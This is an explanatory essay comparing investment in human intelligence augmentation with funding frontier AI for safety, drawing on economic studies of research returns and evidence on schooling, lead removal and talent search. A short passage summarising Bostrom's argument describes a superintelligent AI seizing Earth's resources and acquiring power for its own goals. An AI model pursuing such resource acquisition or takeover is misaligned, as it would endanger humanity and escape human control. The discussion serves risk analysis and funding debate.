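# Making people more capable or funding frontier AI: comparing the returns for safety

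## The two kinds of investment and what counts as a return

A foundation or government that wants the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go safely can spend money in two broad ways. It can invest in people, through schooling, research institutions, biology or better tools, in the hope that more capable people will build and supervise AI more competently. Or it can fund frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the safety research that needs access to them. Writers on the subject call the investment in people human intelligence augmentation, or sometimes amplification. The investment in AI has no settled name, but "frontier AI investment for safety" describes it.

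The two kinds of investment compete for some of the same money and many of the same people. A gifted mathematics graduate who joins an AI company, for example, is not teaching or studying the genetics of cognition. The investments also affect each other, because more capable people may build powerful AI sooner, and better AI may help people think. People have therefore often argued about which should come first, as well as how much to invest in each.

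### Investing in people

*Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as extending the mind's core capacities by improving information processing inside or outside the head. This covers both drugs that help people stay focused and notebooks used as memory aids. Funders need narrower categories because the costs and delays of these enhancements differ so much.

Education and talent search work with the brains people already have. Schools and universities train them, while scholarships, competitions and fellowships find able people the ordinary system would miss and direct them to hard problems. Spending on research institutions (universities, laboratories, funding agencies) changes how well researchers work together. An institution can be counted as a form of intelligence. *SRG 4*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists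 well-organised networks among the book's routes to superintelligence, along with biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces.

Biomedical enhancement alters the body. It includes drugs, implanted electrodes, editing genes in adult brain cells, and selecting or editing genomes before birth. Software such as search engines and programs that catch errors in code helps people think without altering the body.

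Whether such software makes anybody more intelligent is a matter of definition. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish true enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from tools that only help to produce the result. A calculator, for example, gives its user the right product of two large numbers without making them better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" to cover both. The difference matters in practice when a person uses one AI system to check another, because their judgement is then only as good as the tool, which may share the faults of the system being checked.

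Discussions of enhancement usually measure gains in IQ points. An IQ test ranks a person against others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, about one in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 above 145. Cutoffs on this curve are conventions, and *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that it is arbitrary to call ability abnormal once it falls two standard deviations below the average.

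Strong augmentation means a gain of about 30 to 50 IQ points, or 2 to 3.3 standard deviations. A gain of 50 points would take someone of average ability to a level that about one person in 2,300 now reaches. Some proposals aim much higher. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205. It estimates that one person in a trillion would naturally reach that level, so probably nobody alive has. IQ tests score people by comparing them with others, so a score that high is an extrapolation. Even at lower scores, going from 145 to 160 may not add as much to someone's research as going from 100 to 115.

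### Investing in frontier AI

General spending on frontier models pays for chips, data centres, electricity and engineers, and its main product is a more capable model. A funder may defend it on safety grounds, for instance by arguing that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones, or that researchers cannot study the dangers of a system nobody has built. The safety benefit is then a by-product. A narrower kind of spending funds safety work that needs frontier models. It pays people to test the models for dangerous abilities, examine their internal workings, and develop ways to train and supervise them. Some safety research, such as the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would make decisions, needs no frontier model at all, so money for it goes to researchers and their institutions.

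Much of this work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check what it does. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. A project can count as both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful and easier to sell.

Alignment matters so much to these funders because they regard advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps the premises and conclusions of the best-known argument for that view. One premise is that an AI far more capable than people would have the means to take control of the Earth's resources. Another is that a system's ability does not determine its goals, so a highly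 intelligent AI would not necessarily be benevolent. The last is that more resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would share a reason to acquire them. Together, the premises make human extinction a plausible outcome if nobody finds a way to prevent it. Someone who rejects any one of them will expect a much smaller safety benefit from either kind of investment.

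### Economic returns and safety returns

If a government pays for a laboratory whose discoveries raise national income for decades, economists compare the cost with the gain to everyone, including firms and patients who paid nothing towards it. They call the result the social return and express it as an amount of money or a percentage yield. A safety return is the reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe from an extra unit of money or work.

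Economic and safety returns can move in opposite directions. A cheaper way of training AI models might enrich its inventors and their customers but also raise the danger by bringing powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. The evidence for the two returns also differs. Economists can compare countries, industries and decades in which research spending rose or fell, but there is no similar record of civilisations building superintelligent machines, so a safety return is always an estimate that depends on somebody's model or judgement. Safety returns also have a deadline, because a safety discovery does no good if it comes after the catastrophe, whereas a school that raises incomes in 2060 still does some good.

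A funder can convert a safety return into money by putting a price on the catastrophe. If the price is D dollars, a reduction of Δp in its probability is worth D × Δp. At a price of a thousand trillion dollars, a cut of one in a million would be worth a billion. But D depends on how much weight one gives to people not yet born, and reasonable people differ about that by many orders of magnitude. When a funder compares two ways of cutting the same risk, D cancels out, so the funder doesn't need to settle its value. D matters again when the comparison includes ordinary economic benefits, as it does with education, which would be worth paying for even in a world without AI.

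A further distinction is between average and marginal returns. Write p(h, a) for the probability of catastrophe when society spends h on people and a on frontier AI for safety. The average safety return on the money spent on people is the whole reduction divided by the whole sum:

[p(0, a) − p(h, a)] / h

The marginal return is the further reduction from one more dollar, or −∂p/∂h. A funder deciding where to send the next dollar needs to know the marginal return, because the average return describes what past spending achieved.

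Average and marginal returns can rank the options differently. In an invented example, $200 million spent on field A has cut the probability of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, while $100 million spent on field B has cut it by 0.6 points. Field A has the better average return, at 1.25 points per $100 million against 0.6. But if the best ideas in A are used up, another $100 million might cut the probability by only 0.2 points there and by 0.5 points in B, so the next grant should go to B.

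The marginal return on each kind of spending depends on how much society has spent on the other, because access to a frontier model makes an investigator more valuable and helps a skilled investigator more than an unskilled one. For some projects, the marginal return also depends on the size of the investment. A programme of genetic enhancement may produce nothing useful until the last technical obstacle is overcome, so a small grant could have a marginal return near zero even though the finished programme would be worth a great deal. A foundation with a few million dollars and a government with many billions might therefore be right to make different choices from the same estimates.

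### From Engelbart to Bostrom

Proposals to augment human intelligence are older than the worry about AI. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the US Air Force's research office, the engineer Douglas Engelbart began by observing that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output. He wanted to increase people's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and solve the problems in it. He listed four means by which culture already extends what people can do: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He wanted to improve the whole system, made up of a trained person and the tools, concepts and procedures that person uses.

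Engelbart wrote that a person's intellectual effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", since dozens of disciplines could still improve the system around the person. He argued that researchers should pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programming, where better tools would help to build better tools. In his main illustration, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer, the architect's "clerk", draws the views and does the sums, so he was not choosing between people and thinking machines.

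Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did compare the two. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and named intelligence amplification as an alternative to AI. He thought it "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI", reasoning that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. The projects he suggested were mostly modest, and included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and networks that would make groups more effective than their members. He did not want AI research to lose funding, because he expected each field to help the other.

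Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he admitted that he could not show it and was willing to defend only the claim that it would be easier. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. People also carry instincts from millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, doubted even that one in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He considered the extreme case of scanning a human brain into a computer and upgrading it, and argued that anyone able to do this would already have more computing power, and probably better cognitive science, than building an AI requires. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when building the aircraft would be easier. As for milder enhancement, he argued that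 unless it produces minds beyond the present human range, a funder might do as well to find an exceptionally able living person and set that person to work. Talent search is therefore an alternative to biomedical enhancement as well as a complement to it.

Yudkowsky's main argument was about timing. Putting off AI safety work in the expectation that augmented people would do it better could be fatal if AI came first, while starting early would do no harm if augmentation came first. He had considered both fields at the start of his career and chosen AI, mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time. He claimed no great confidence that AI was the easier or safer route, and said he would welcome being wrong about the timing.

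Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the question of order as a case of a general rule, the principle of differential technological development, which recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, above all those that reduce existential risk. Betz shows that the rule does not settle whether to slow or speed up cognitive enhancement. Enhancement is itself a path towards superintelligence, but it would also help people with the control problem, that of keeping a superintelligent system safe.

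Bostrom's own answer, in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, September 2014), was that the most attractive path might be to enhance human cognition first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He expected smarter people to make faster progress in computer science and so bring machine superintelligence sooner, but not to keep up with it. He still thought enhancement worthwhile on balance, provided that "a more competent breed of human" oversaw the transition. In the meantime, he wanted some of the best living mathematicians to start on the control problem.

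### Three positions

The most radical view today is that governments should halt frontier AI development and use the time to augment people. Yudkowsky, now writing with Nate Soares, takes this position in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect augmented people to lose any race against unrestrained AI, and compare the attempt to starting work on a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. But they think augmented people might help humanity find a way out of the danger.

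Others would use frontier AI to do the safety research. AI systems can work in large numbers and without rest, and supporters think money does the most good when it is spent on having these systems work on alignment before they become too powerful to control. The plan requires that people can tell sound safety research from research that only looks sound.

A more cautious view is that funders should spread their resources over both, because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. A mixed portfolio funds work on present models in case it arrives soon, and some slower investments in people in case it takes longer. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related argument for preparing on many fronts, since AI might compress a century of discoveries into a decade.

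## What public spending on research has returned

Public research has the longest record of the slower investments in people. Governments have paid for laboratories, grants and doctoral training for most of a century, and economists have tried to estimate the economic returns. Their results don't measure reductions in risk, but they give an idea of how much a dollar of research can achieve and how long it takes.

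The returns on public research are hard to measure because the benefits of a discovery spread widely, often decades later. Governments may also spend more on research when the economy is strong or when a field already looks promising, so a rise in income after a rise in funding is, by itself, weak evidence that the funding caused it.

### Dividing growth by research spending

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing individual discoveries altogether. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. The country saves one year's research budget, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. In each future year it is poorer by one year's growth. The value of that loss, divided by the saving, is the average return on research:

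benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the yearly growth of income per person and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of waiting. Dividing g by r gives the present value of being g percent richer for ever. The bottom of the fraction, x / y, is the share of national income that goes to research. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year, and public and private research together have taken about 2.7 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). With a discount rate of 5 percent:

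(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 0.36 / 0.027 ≈ 13.3

The average dollar of research returns about $13 in benefits. This figure accounts for the cost of failed projects and subtracts the sales that one firm's invention takes from another. But it depends on the discount rate, falling from $66.70 at 1 percent to $6.70 at 10 percent.

The calculation also assumes that research causes all growth and pays off at once. Neither is true, so Jones and Summers make several corrections. Many ideas raise output only after firms have built them into new equipment. US firms' net investment has averaged 4.0 percent of GDP since 1960, and adding this to the 2.7 percent for research raises the cost to 6.7 percent and lowers the return to $5.30. Correcting separately for delay gives a return of $9.60 if research takes 6.5 years to pay off, a middling estimate across basic research, applied research and product development.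 If it takes 20 years, the return is $4.90. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative figure.

With both corrections combined, and firms buying the new equipment when the ideas come into use, the return on the same numbers falls to a little under $5 for a delay of 6.5 years and a little over $3 for a delay of 20. Some growth may also need no investment, as when workers get better at a job by doing it. If half of all growth came about this way, every figure would halve.

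Other corrections raise the return. Price statistics tend to miss improvements in the quality of goods, so real growth may be faster than the official figure. In 1996 a US commission estimated that consumer prices had risen 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the official index showed. Adding those 1.1 points to annual growth would raise the original $13.30 to $21.50. GDP also mostly leaves out the benefit of longer lives.

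### Following votes in Congress

Jones and Summers count all research together, so their method cannot show whether public money earns a higher or lower return than private money. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) isolates the public part by studying decisions of the US Congress. The latest version, from December 2025, uses every appropriation (a law that lets an agency commit money) for research at five agencies between 1947 and 2019. The agencies are the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, which together account for about 90 percent of federal research spending.

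Fieldhouse and Mertens identified 257 large changes, meaning an increase of at least 5 percent after inflation or a cut of at least 2.5 percent. They read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. In 46 cases the reason was the state of the economy, and they excluded these. The NIH, for example, got extra money in the 2009 stimulus package, and the recovery that followed could have made its research look more productive than it was. Congress made the other 211 changes for other reasons, such as putting a man on the moon, reducing deaths from cancer or meeting a long-term deficit target.

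Those changes count as unplanned only in the sense that the state of the economy did not prompt Congress to make them. Congress may still have given money to fields that were about to advance quickly anyway, so Fieldhouse and Mertens controlled for earlier data that might have predicted both the funding and the progress. These data include past appropriations and productivity, the existing stock of public and private research, and share prices in high-tech, manufacturing and health companies, which tend to rise when investors expect a new technology. They also dated each change from the appropriation, because firms and universities may have been expecting the money for years by the time an agency spends it.

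The study estimates how a change in funding affects total factor productivity, the output that more labour and capital do not explain, in each quarter for up to 15 years. It scales the results to an increase in civilian research (officially "nondefense") that raises the government's stock of research capital by 1 percent at its peak. Productivity hardly moves for several years, then climbs slowly, and by the fifteenth year is about 0.2 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect is statistically clear only from about the eighth year.

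Other measures rise earlier, as one would expect if research were the cause. The number of researchers rises by up to 0.5 percent between the third and eighth years. An index of economically valuable patents rises by up to 2 percent between the seventh and thirteenth years. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering peaks after about ten years, at more than 1 percent above its previous level.

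### What a return of 140 to 210 percent means

Some of the gain in productivity comes from schools, roads and other public works, which also expand after an increase in civilian research. Excluding that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1 percent more government research capital raises productivity by about 0.11 percent. This capital is worth about 6 percent of GDP, so an extra 1 percent of it costs 0.06 percent of GDP and yields about 0.11 percent of GDP a year, a return of roughly 180 percent. Their estimates run from 140 to 210 percent, depending on the method. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150 to 300 percent.

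It would be a mistake to read this as a grant of $1 that pays $1.80 every year for ever. The extra dollar of research capital pays $1.80 a year while it lasts, but ideas go out of date. The US national accounts write research capital down by about 16 percent a year, so somebody has to spend 16 cents a year to keep the dollar whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens convert their preferred return of 171 percent into a benefit per dollar spent, using a discount rate of 7 percent:

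1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16) ≈ 7.43

The $7.43 is the number to compare with Jones and Summers's result, which would be $9.50 at the same discount rate.

Public research seems to do better than private research, for which Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an estimated return to society of 55 percent. A likely reason is that 34 cents of each federal dollar for civilian research goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar. Firms have little reason to pay for knowledge that their competitors can use too. The economist Arnaud Dyèvre used a different method, matching American firms to patents and using differences in how lenient patent examiners are. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that Dyèvre's estimates put the spillover benefits of public research at two to three times those of private research. Dyèvre attributes about a third of the postwar slowdown in US productivity to the decline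 in public research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown after the 1960s to it.

The evidence on defence research is inconclusive. After an increase in defence appropriations, productivity seems to rise between the second and eighth years and then fall, although the fall is mostly too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Estimates of the lasting effect are negative in some versions of the analysis and positive in others, all with wide margins of error. Secrecy may keep military discoveries from civilian firms. The Department of Defense also spends most of its research money on developing particular weapons and systems (89 percent in 2015). But the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear, and a study of several rich countries found that defence research raised productivity growth.

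The difference between defence and civilian research matters when governments cut budgets. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens show that recent rounds of US deficit reduction cut mainly defence research. Even if those cuts had only mild economic effects, that would be weak evidence about the effects of cutting civilian research.

### The Congressional Budget Office's model

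The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost and effects of policies for the US Congress. In a July 2026 working paper, *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, its economists Campbell, Nelson and colleagues consider a proposal for Congress to add $30 billion a year to civilian research from 2027 to 2036, about a third of what it spends on such research now. They estimate the effects over 30 years in two ways.

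The capital-stock approach treats research much as the CBO treats roads. Spending adds to a stock of knowledge, the stock raises productivity after a delay, and part of it becomes obsolete each year. The main difficulty is estimating the rate of obsolescence. The usual rate of 16 percent a year describes how fast an invention stops earning money for its owner, but others may keep learning from it long after that. Campbell and colleagues looked instead at how quickly new patents stop citing old ones. After a peak, citations fall by 4 to 12 percent a year, depending on the method, and the model uses an average of 7 percent. They know of no other research on this rate since the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out the problem in 1979.

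The components approach starts from what the money buys. About 54 percent of federal money for civilian research pays for people and 46 percent for equipment, buildings and other costs. The money for people brings more of them into research, but only while the funding continues. It also pays for doctoral training, which makes a researcher more productive for the rest of a career. Campbell and colleagues estimate this gain in productivity mainly from patents. Among researchers with a doctorate, 19 percent had been named on a patent application in the previous five years, against 10 percent of those with a master's degree and 7 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. They assume that a researcher who does not patent contributes half as much as one who does, but admit there is little evidence for any particular figure.

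If the government borrows the money, each dollar spent adds $5.15 to GDP over 30 years, in present value, under the capital-stock approach and $1.98 under the components approach. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) weights the two equally, which gives $3.57. If Congress cuts other spending instead of borrowing, the average is $3.82. A year earlier, the CBO's *Preliminary Analysis* (2025) of civilian research spending put the benefit of the same policy, $30 billion a year, at $7.00 to $7.60 per dollar, about twice as much.

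| Estimate | Research covered | Benefit per dollar | Discount rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Summers, uncorrected | All US research, public and private | $13.30 | 5% | For ever |
| Jones and Summers, with investment in equipment | All US research, public and private | $5.30 | 5% | For ever |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Government civilian research | $6.09 to $9.13 | 7% | For ever |
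| Congressional Budget Office, 2025 | Federal civilian research | $7.00 to $7.60 | 7% | 30 years |
| Campbell and colleagues, capital stock | Federal civilian research | $5.15 to $5.41 | 7% | 30 years |
| Campbell and colleagues, components | Federal civilian research | $1.98 to $2.24 | 7% | 30 years |

Some of the spread comes from what each calculation includes. For example, Fieldhouse and Mertens treat research capital as fully productive from the start when they convert their results into dollars, while the CBO's model includes delays of many years. The economists also disagree about whether research pays for itself. Fieldhouse and Mertens think it does in the long run, because a bigger economy produces more tax revenue. Campbell and colleagues find that each borrowed dollar spent on research adds $2.32 to federal deficits over 30 years. Extra debt and faster growth both raise interest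 rates, which increases what the government pays on its existing debt. If Congress funds the research by cutting other spending instead, they find that the cost falls to 11 cents.

### Particular programmes

Other economists have studied single programmes, because national estimates cannot show which research paid off. In the oldest well-known example, Griliches added up several decades of research costs for hybrid corn and compared them with the value of the extra harvests. He estimated in 1958 that each dollar of research had produced at least $7. Jones and Summers report that later studies of public agricultural research typically find returns above 40 percent a year. They also point out that such studies favour successes like hybrid corn, because economists seldom write about research that failed.

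Recent studies look for cases in which chance or bureaucracy gave similar projects different amounts of money. *Estimating the economic and budgetary effects of research investments* (Gullo, Page and colleagues, 2024) describes two such studies. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat connected NIH grants to the patents that cited the resulting research, and those patents to new drugs. They relied on features of NIH funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied Department of Energy grants to small firms, using the fact that only some states match the federal money. In both studies the benefits spread widely, and firms captured at most half of the returns.

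The NIH study also found, as Campbell and colleagues note, that an extra dollar for one area, such as cancer, was at least as likely to lead to drug patents in other areas, such as heart disease, as in its own. Separate work on NIH grants found that basic and applied projects led to patents about equally often and after similar delays. If AI research works the same way, funders can choose which questions to study but have much less control over who uses the results. Money for safety research might then help make AI more powerful, and general computer science might prove useful for safety.

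Large government missions can change where research happens for decades. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that US research programmes during the Second World War fuelled the growth of technology clusters after the war. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that NASA's spending during the moon programme had lasting effects on manufacturing in the places that received it. Such studies compare one place with another, so they may overstate the gain to the country. A town's new laboratory may employ scientists who would have done similar work somewhere else.

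### How far the evidence can be trusted

The national estimates depend heavily on a few unusual years. NASA grew enormously during the space race, and its budget accounts for most of the variation that Fieldhouse and Mertens use. Leaving NASA out hardly changes their central estimate, but it widens the range of returns compatible with the data from about 110 to 220 percent to about 60 to 400 percent. In one version that leaves out NASA and separates defence from civilian research, they cannot rule out a return of zero. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s also weakens the evidence.

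This matters more because today's research budget differs from that of 1965. In 2024 NASA accounted for about 13 percent of federal spending on civilian research, while more than half went to the Department of Health and Human Services, mostly for the NIH. A funder who applies the historical return to medical research, or to the study of AI, assumes that these fields yield returns similar to those from rocketry.

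The CBO's model is not an independent check either, because Campbell and colleagues take the effect on productivity mainly from Fieldhouse and Mertens. They know of no other source for the effect on the national number of researchers or doctorates. They acknowledge that they rely on this one paper and say they have compared parts of it with other work. Of two other recent studies of research and productivity, one implies a larger effect and the other a smaller one.

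Another doubt is that Jones and Summers's formula gives an average return, which can be much higher than the return on an extra dollar. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find, because it takes ever more research effort to keep productivity growing at the same rate. If they are right, an extra researcher today might achieve much less than the average researcher of the past.

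Jones and Summers respond with a model in which the growth of knowledge depends on the number of researchers, L, and the existing level of knowledge, A:

growth rate = δ × A^(θ − 1) × L^σ

The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent σ describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is 0.23, doubling them raises progress by only 17 percent, perhaps because many duplicate each other's work. The exponent θ describes the effect of past discoveries. It is positive if they make new ones easier, as calculus and computers have done, and negative if people have already found the easiest ideas. In this model:

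marginal return = average return × σ / [1 + (σ − θ)(g / r)]

Nobody knows σ and θ exactly, but they have to fit the growth that has occurred. Jones and Summers assume that research effort has grown by 2 percent a year. If past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, σ must then be 0.9, and the marginal return is $9.00, compared with the average of $13.30. If past discoveries make new ones much harder to find, the marginal return is higher, at $11.40, because progress has continued despite this difficulty and each extra researcher must therefore be contributing a lot. The lowest return in their range, $3.70, comes from the opposite case, in which past discoveries make new ones much easier to find and extra researchers add little.

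So the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not make more research a bad investment. But these figures are probably too optimistic. They start from the uncorrected $13.30, and applying the same range of adjustments to the conservative $5 would give a marginal return of $1.40 to $4.30. The figures also depend on how fast research effort has had to grow. If sustaining the same progress required research effort to grow 4 percent a year, the $9.00 would become about $5.20.

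This problem affects the two other national estimates less because they concern changes in funding. Campbell and colleagues found no strong sign that returns diminish for increases of up to $30 billion a year, though they say they have no basis for judging larger ones. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving used Jones and Summers's method as the basis for its own model of marginal returns. It concluded that some work on science policy and skilled immigration would probably meet its standard for global health and wellbeing grants, but remained sceptical that speeding up innovation should be society's main priority.

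### Why productivity is a poor measure of safety

Productivity rises when people get more output from the same labour and capital, regardless of what the output is or what dangers come with it. A discovery that prevented a catastrophe might not show up in productivity figures at all, because economists would be comparing the world with a past in which no such catastrophe had happened.

Medical research raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Health takes up about 30 percent of US research spending, and much of its benefit is longer life, which GDP hardly counts. The economist William Nordhaus valued a life at $3 million in 1990 prices and found that longer lives had been worth more to Americans than all the measured growth in their consumption. A return based on productivity alone would miss most of that. Nordhaus could use a century of death records to measure how much longer people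 were living, but AI safety has no comparable record.

The evidence about timing is more useful. After Congress approves money for research, agencies spend about three-quarters of it within two years, but the last of it can take seven. The CBO's components approach uses a five-year lag between a rise in patenting and a rise in productivity. In its capital-stock approach, the effects on productivity grow for 15 years after the money is spent and then fade over the next 15. In the test case of $30 billion a year, each borrowed dollar eventually adds $3.57 to GDP, but only 48 cents of that comes in the first ten years, and part of the 48 cents is the ordinary short-term stimulus from government spending.

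AI safety research need not be as slow. A private foundation can pay out grants faster than Congress, and a new safety method has to reach only a handful of AI companies rather than spread through the whole economy, as a new industrial process must. But training researchers takes time no matter who funds it. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, hiring picks up about three years after an appropriation, while the number of new doctorates does not clearly rise until the seventh or eighth year. A funder who expects dangerous AI within five years would get more from hiring people who can already do the research than from training new ones. If dangerous AI is 15 or more years away, training becomes a much better investment, because its effects continue after the grant ends.

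## Education, talent search and the training of safety researchers

Researchers have measured separate parts of the path from the classroom to AI safety work, but nobody has followed a large group of people along all of it. The parts differ greatly in length. A child born today will not start doing research for 20 to 25 years, while a fellowship can move an able graduate into safety research within months.

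### What a year of school adds

People with more schooling do better on intelligence tests, partly because children who do well on tests stay in school longer. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 42 datasets on about 616,000 people, all from studies that had a way to separate this from the effect of schooling on test scores.

One group of studies compares adults who had similar scores as children but then spent different lengths of time in education. Another uses changes in the law. In the 1960s, for example, Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, earlier in some municipalities than in others. Brinch and Galloway compared the test scores of young men entering military service and estimated that each extra year of school had added about 3.7 IQ points. The remaining studies use birthday cutoffs for starting school, because children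 born just before and just after a cutoff are nearly the same age but can differ by a year of schooling.

| Comparison | Average age at the final test | IQ points per extra year | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with similar childhood scores | 63 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law | 48 | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| Children either side of a birthday cutoff | 10 | 5.23 | 4.24 |

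The last column allows for the possibility that studies with small effects went unpublished.

The birthday studies give the largest figure, but it is the least useful to a funder because the children were only about ten years old, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether their advantage lasted into adulthood. Their advantage was also bigger on tests of school subjects such as arithmetic (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points). In the other two groups of studies the gains last for decades, but among adults with similar childhood scores they shrink from about 2.2 points per year of education at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83.

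Changes in the law have a different limitation, because they affect only pupils who would otherwise have left school early, and few of those pupils were heading for a career in research. The effect of university matters more for future researchers, but the evidence on it is weaker. Universities don't admit people by birthday, so the studies have to rely on childhood test scores, which measure ability imperfectly. If two people both scored 110 at the age of ten and only one later went to university, that person was probably abler all along, but the usual method counts the difference as an effect of university.

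Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, tried to remove the error. They went back to a British study that had tested people at the ages of 10 and 34, and assumed that

adult IQ = b × years of higher education + c × true IQ at the start + error

Eriksson and colleagues then simulated the errors in both tests, re-estimating b and c until the estimates stopped changing. The usual estimate of b is about 1 IQ point per year of education, but theirs was 0.4, with somewhat more of the gain in the first two years. At that rate, a four-year degree adds less than 2 points, compared with 30 to 50 points for strong augmentation. They corrected only one dataset, which used a numeracy test to measure adult intelligence. But they point out that none of the studies of higher education in the 2018 meta-analysis had allowed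 for errors in the childhood tests.

It is also unclear whether the extra points reflect better reasoning in general or particular skills that the tests reward. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell, because most of the studies reported scores on separate tests rather than a measure of general ability. Judd, Kievit and Lerch (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, looked for lasting effects of the year that Britain added to compulsory schooling in 1972. Brain scans taken decades later showed no difference between people born just before and just after the cutoff. The extra year may still have taught students something, since learning need not show up on a scan, and only about a tenth of these volunteers would have left school earlier under the old law.

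For a funder, the most important gap in the evidence is whether IQ points gained through schooling make people better at their jobs. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested this. People with high scores tend to perform better at work, but most of them did not get their scores from an extra year at school.

### Removing lead

Lead harms children's developing brains, so reducing their exposure is another way to raise test scores. It may be far cheaper than schooling, although the evidence on cost is thin. A commenter on *New cause area*, an online post arguing for genetic enhancement, put the cost of the charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project's work at less than $1 per IQ point, but gave no source. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, reducing lead exposure would probably still be cheaper than schooling. If a year of school costs $1,000, which would be cheap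 in a rich country, and adds 2 IQ points, each point costs $500.

A small IQ gain for everyone has a surprisingly large effect at the top of the range. In a population with an average IQ of 100, about 1,350 people in a million score above 145. If everyone gained one point, about 1,680 would, an increase of 24 percent. If each point cost $1 per person, each additional person above 145 would cost roughly $3,000.

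This calculation assumes that the ablest children gain as much as the rest. Some evidence supports this for schooling. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that the benefit of school did not depend on a child's polygenic score, a prediction of ability that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. It is a guess that the same holds for lead.

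Even if it does, the extra high scorers would be small children, at least two decades away from research. A country can also remove its lead only once, as *New cause area*'s author replied to the commenter. And many of the children would grow up in poor countries, where even teenagers of proven ability often don't become scientists.

### Finding people who are already exceptional

The best evidence for that last point comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which each country can send up to six school pupils to attempt six hard problems. For *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked up the mathematics doctorates, publications and citations of all 4,710 people whose last olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. Everyone in a given year had faced the same problems, so Agarwal and Gaule could compare people from rich and poor countries who had shown the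 same ability as teenagers, whether that ability was innate or came from practice.

Each extra point on the mathematical olympiad, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Among people who went on to a doctorate in mathematics, olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten best departments. If discoveries in AI safety are as concentrated among a few people as discoveries in mathematics, finding one of those people could be worth more than raising thousands of people's scores by a point or two.

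It would also be about ten years quicker than starting with a newborn, though still slow. Of the contestants who earned a doctorate in mathematics, 90 percent did so within 13 years of their last olympiad.

Country of origin made a large difference. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, and about half as likely to earn one at a top department. Agarwal and Gaule report that they produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations. (These are differences in logarithms. Converted to ordinary percentages, the gaps are nearer 29 and 43 percent.)

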